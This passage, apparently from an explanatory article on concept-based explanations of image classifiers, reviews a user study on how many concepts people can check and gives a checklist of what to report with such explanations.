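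Ramaswamy and colleagues used small groups, with 50 participants for the list of 32 concepts and 25 for each of the other explanations. If the standard deviations they report describe differences between participants, recognition fell by about 15 points from 8 to 32 concepts, with a 95% interval from 2 to 28. The advantage of eight concepts over example images was about 5 points, with an interval from −10 to 20. The study gives reasonable evidence that long lists are harder to check, but it can't show whether concepts help people predict the output.

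When the participants saw how accuracy improved with longer lists, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. This limit is based on the preferences of participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list. But the recognition rate was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, so anyone who needs readers to check each concept should probably set a lower limit.

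### What to report with an explanation

Readers can judge an attribute-based explanation only if they know how the analyst produced it. The following information takes little space:

- **Counts per concept.** Give the number of present, absent and blank labels for each concept, by class if possible. "Striped: 140 present, 610 absent, 9,250 blank" tells a reader more than the size of the dataset. Add an interval to any rate based on few images, and say how many concepts the search covered.
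- **Treatment of blanks.** Say whether blanks counted as absent, stayed out of the calculation or received machine labels. Repeat the analysis with another treatment and list the main weights or names that change.
- **Share of predictions reproduced.** Measure it on images that played no part in the fitting, and give it for each class. Put it beside the share for always guessing the most common output and the ceiling from the network's own features.
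- **Result on a second image set.** Match the two vocabularies first, then report which names or weights stayed the same, which changed and which could not be compared because one set lacked the concept. For concept vectors, also give the results for several layers and sets of negatives.
- **An intervention test.** Change or remove the attribute in a stated number of images and report how much the output moves. Make a change of similar size to something irrelevant in the same images, and report that effect too.
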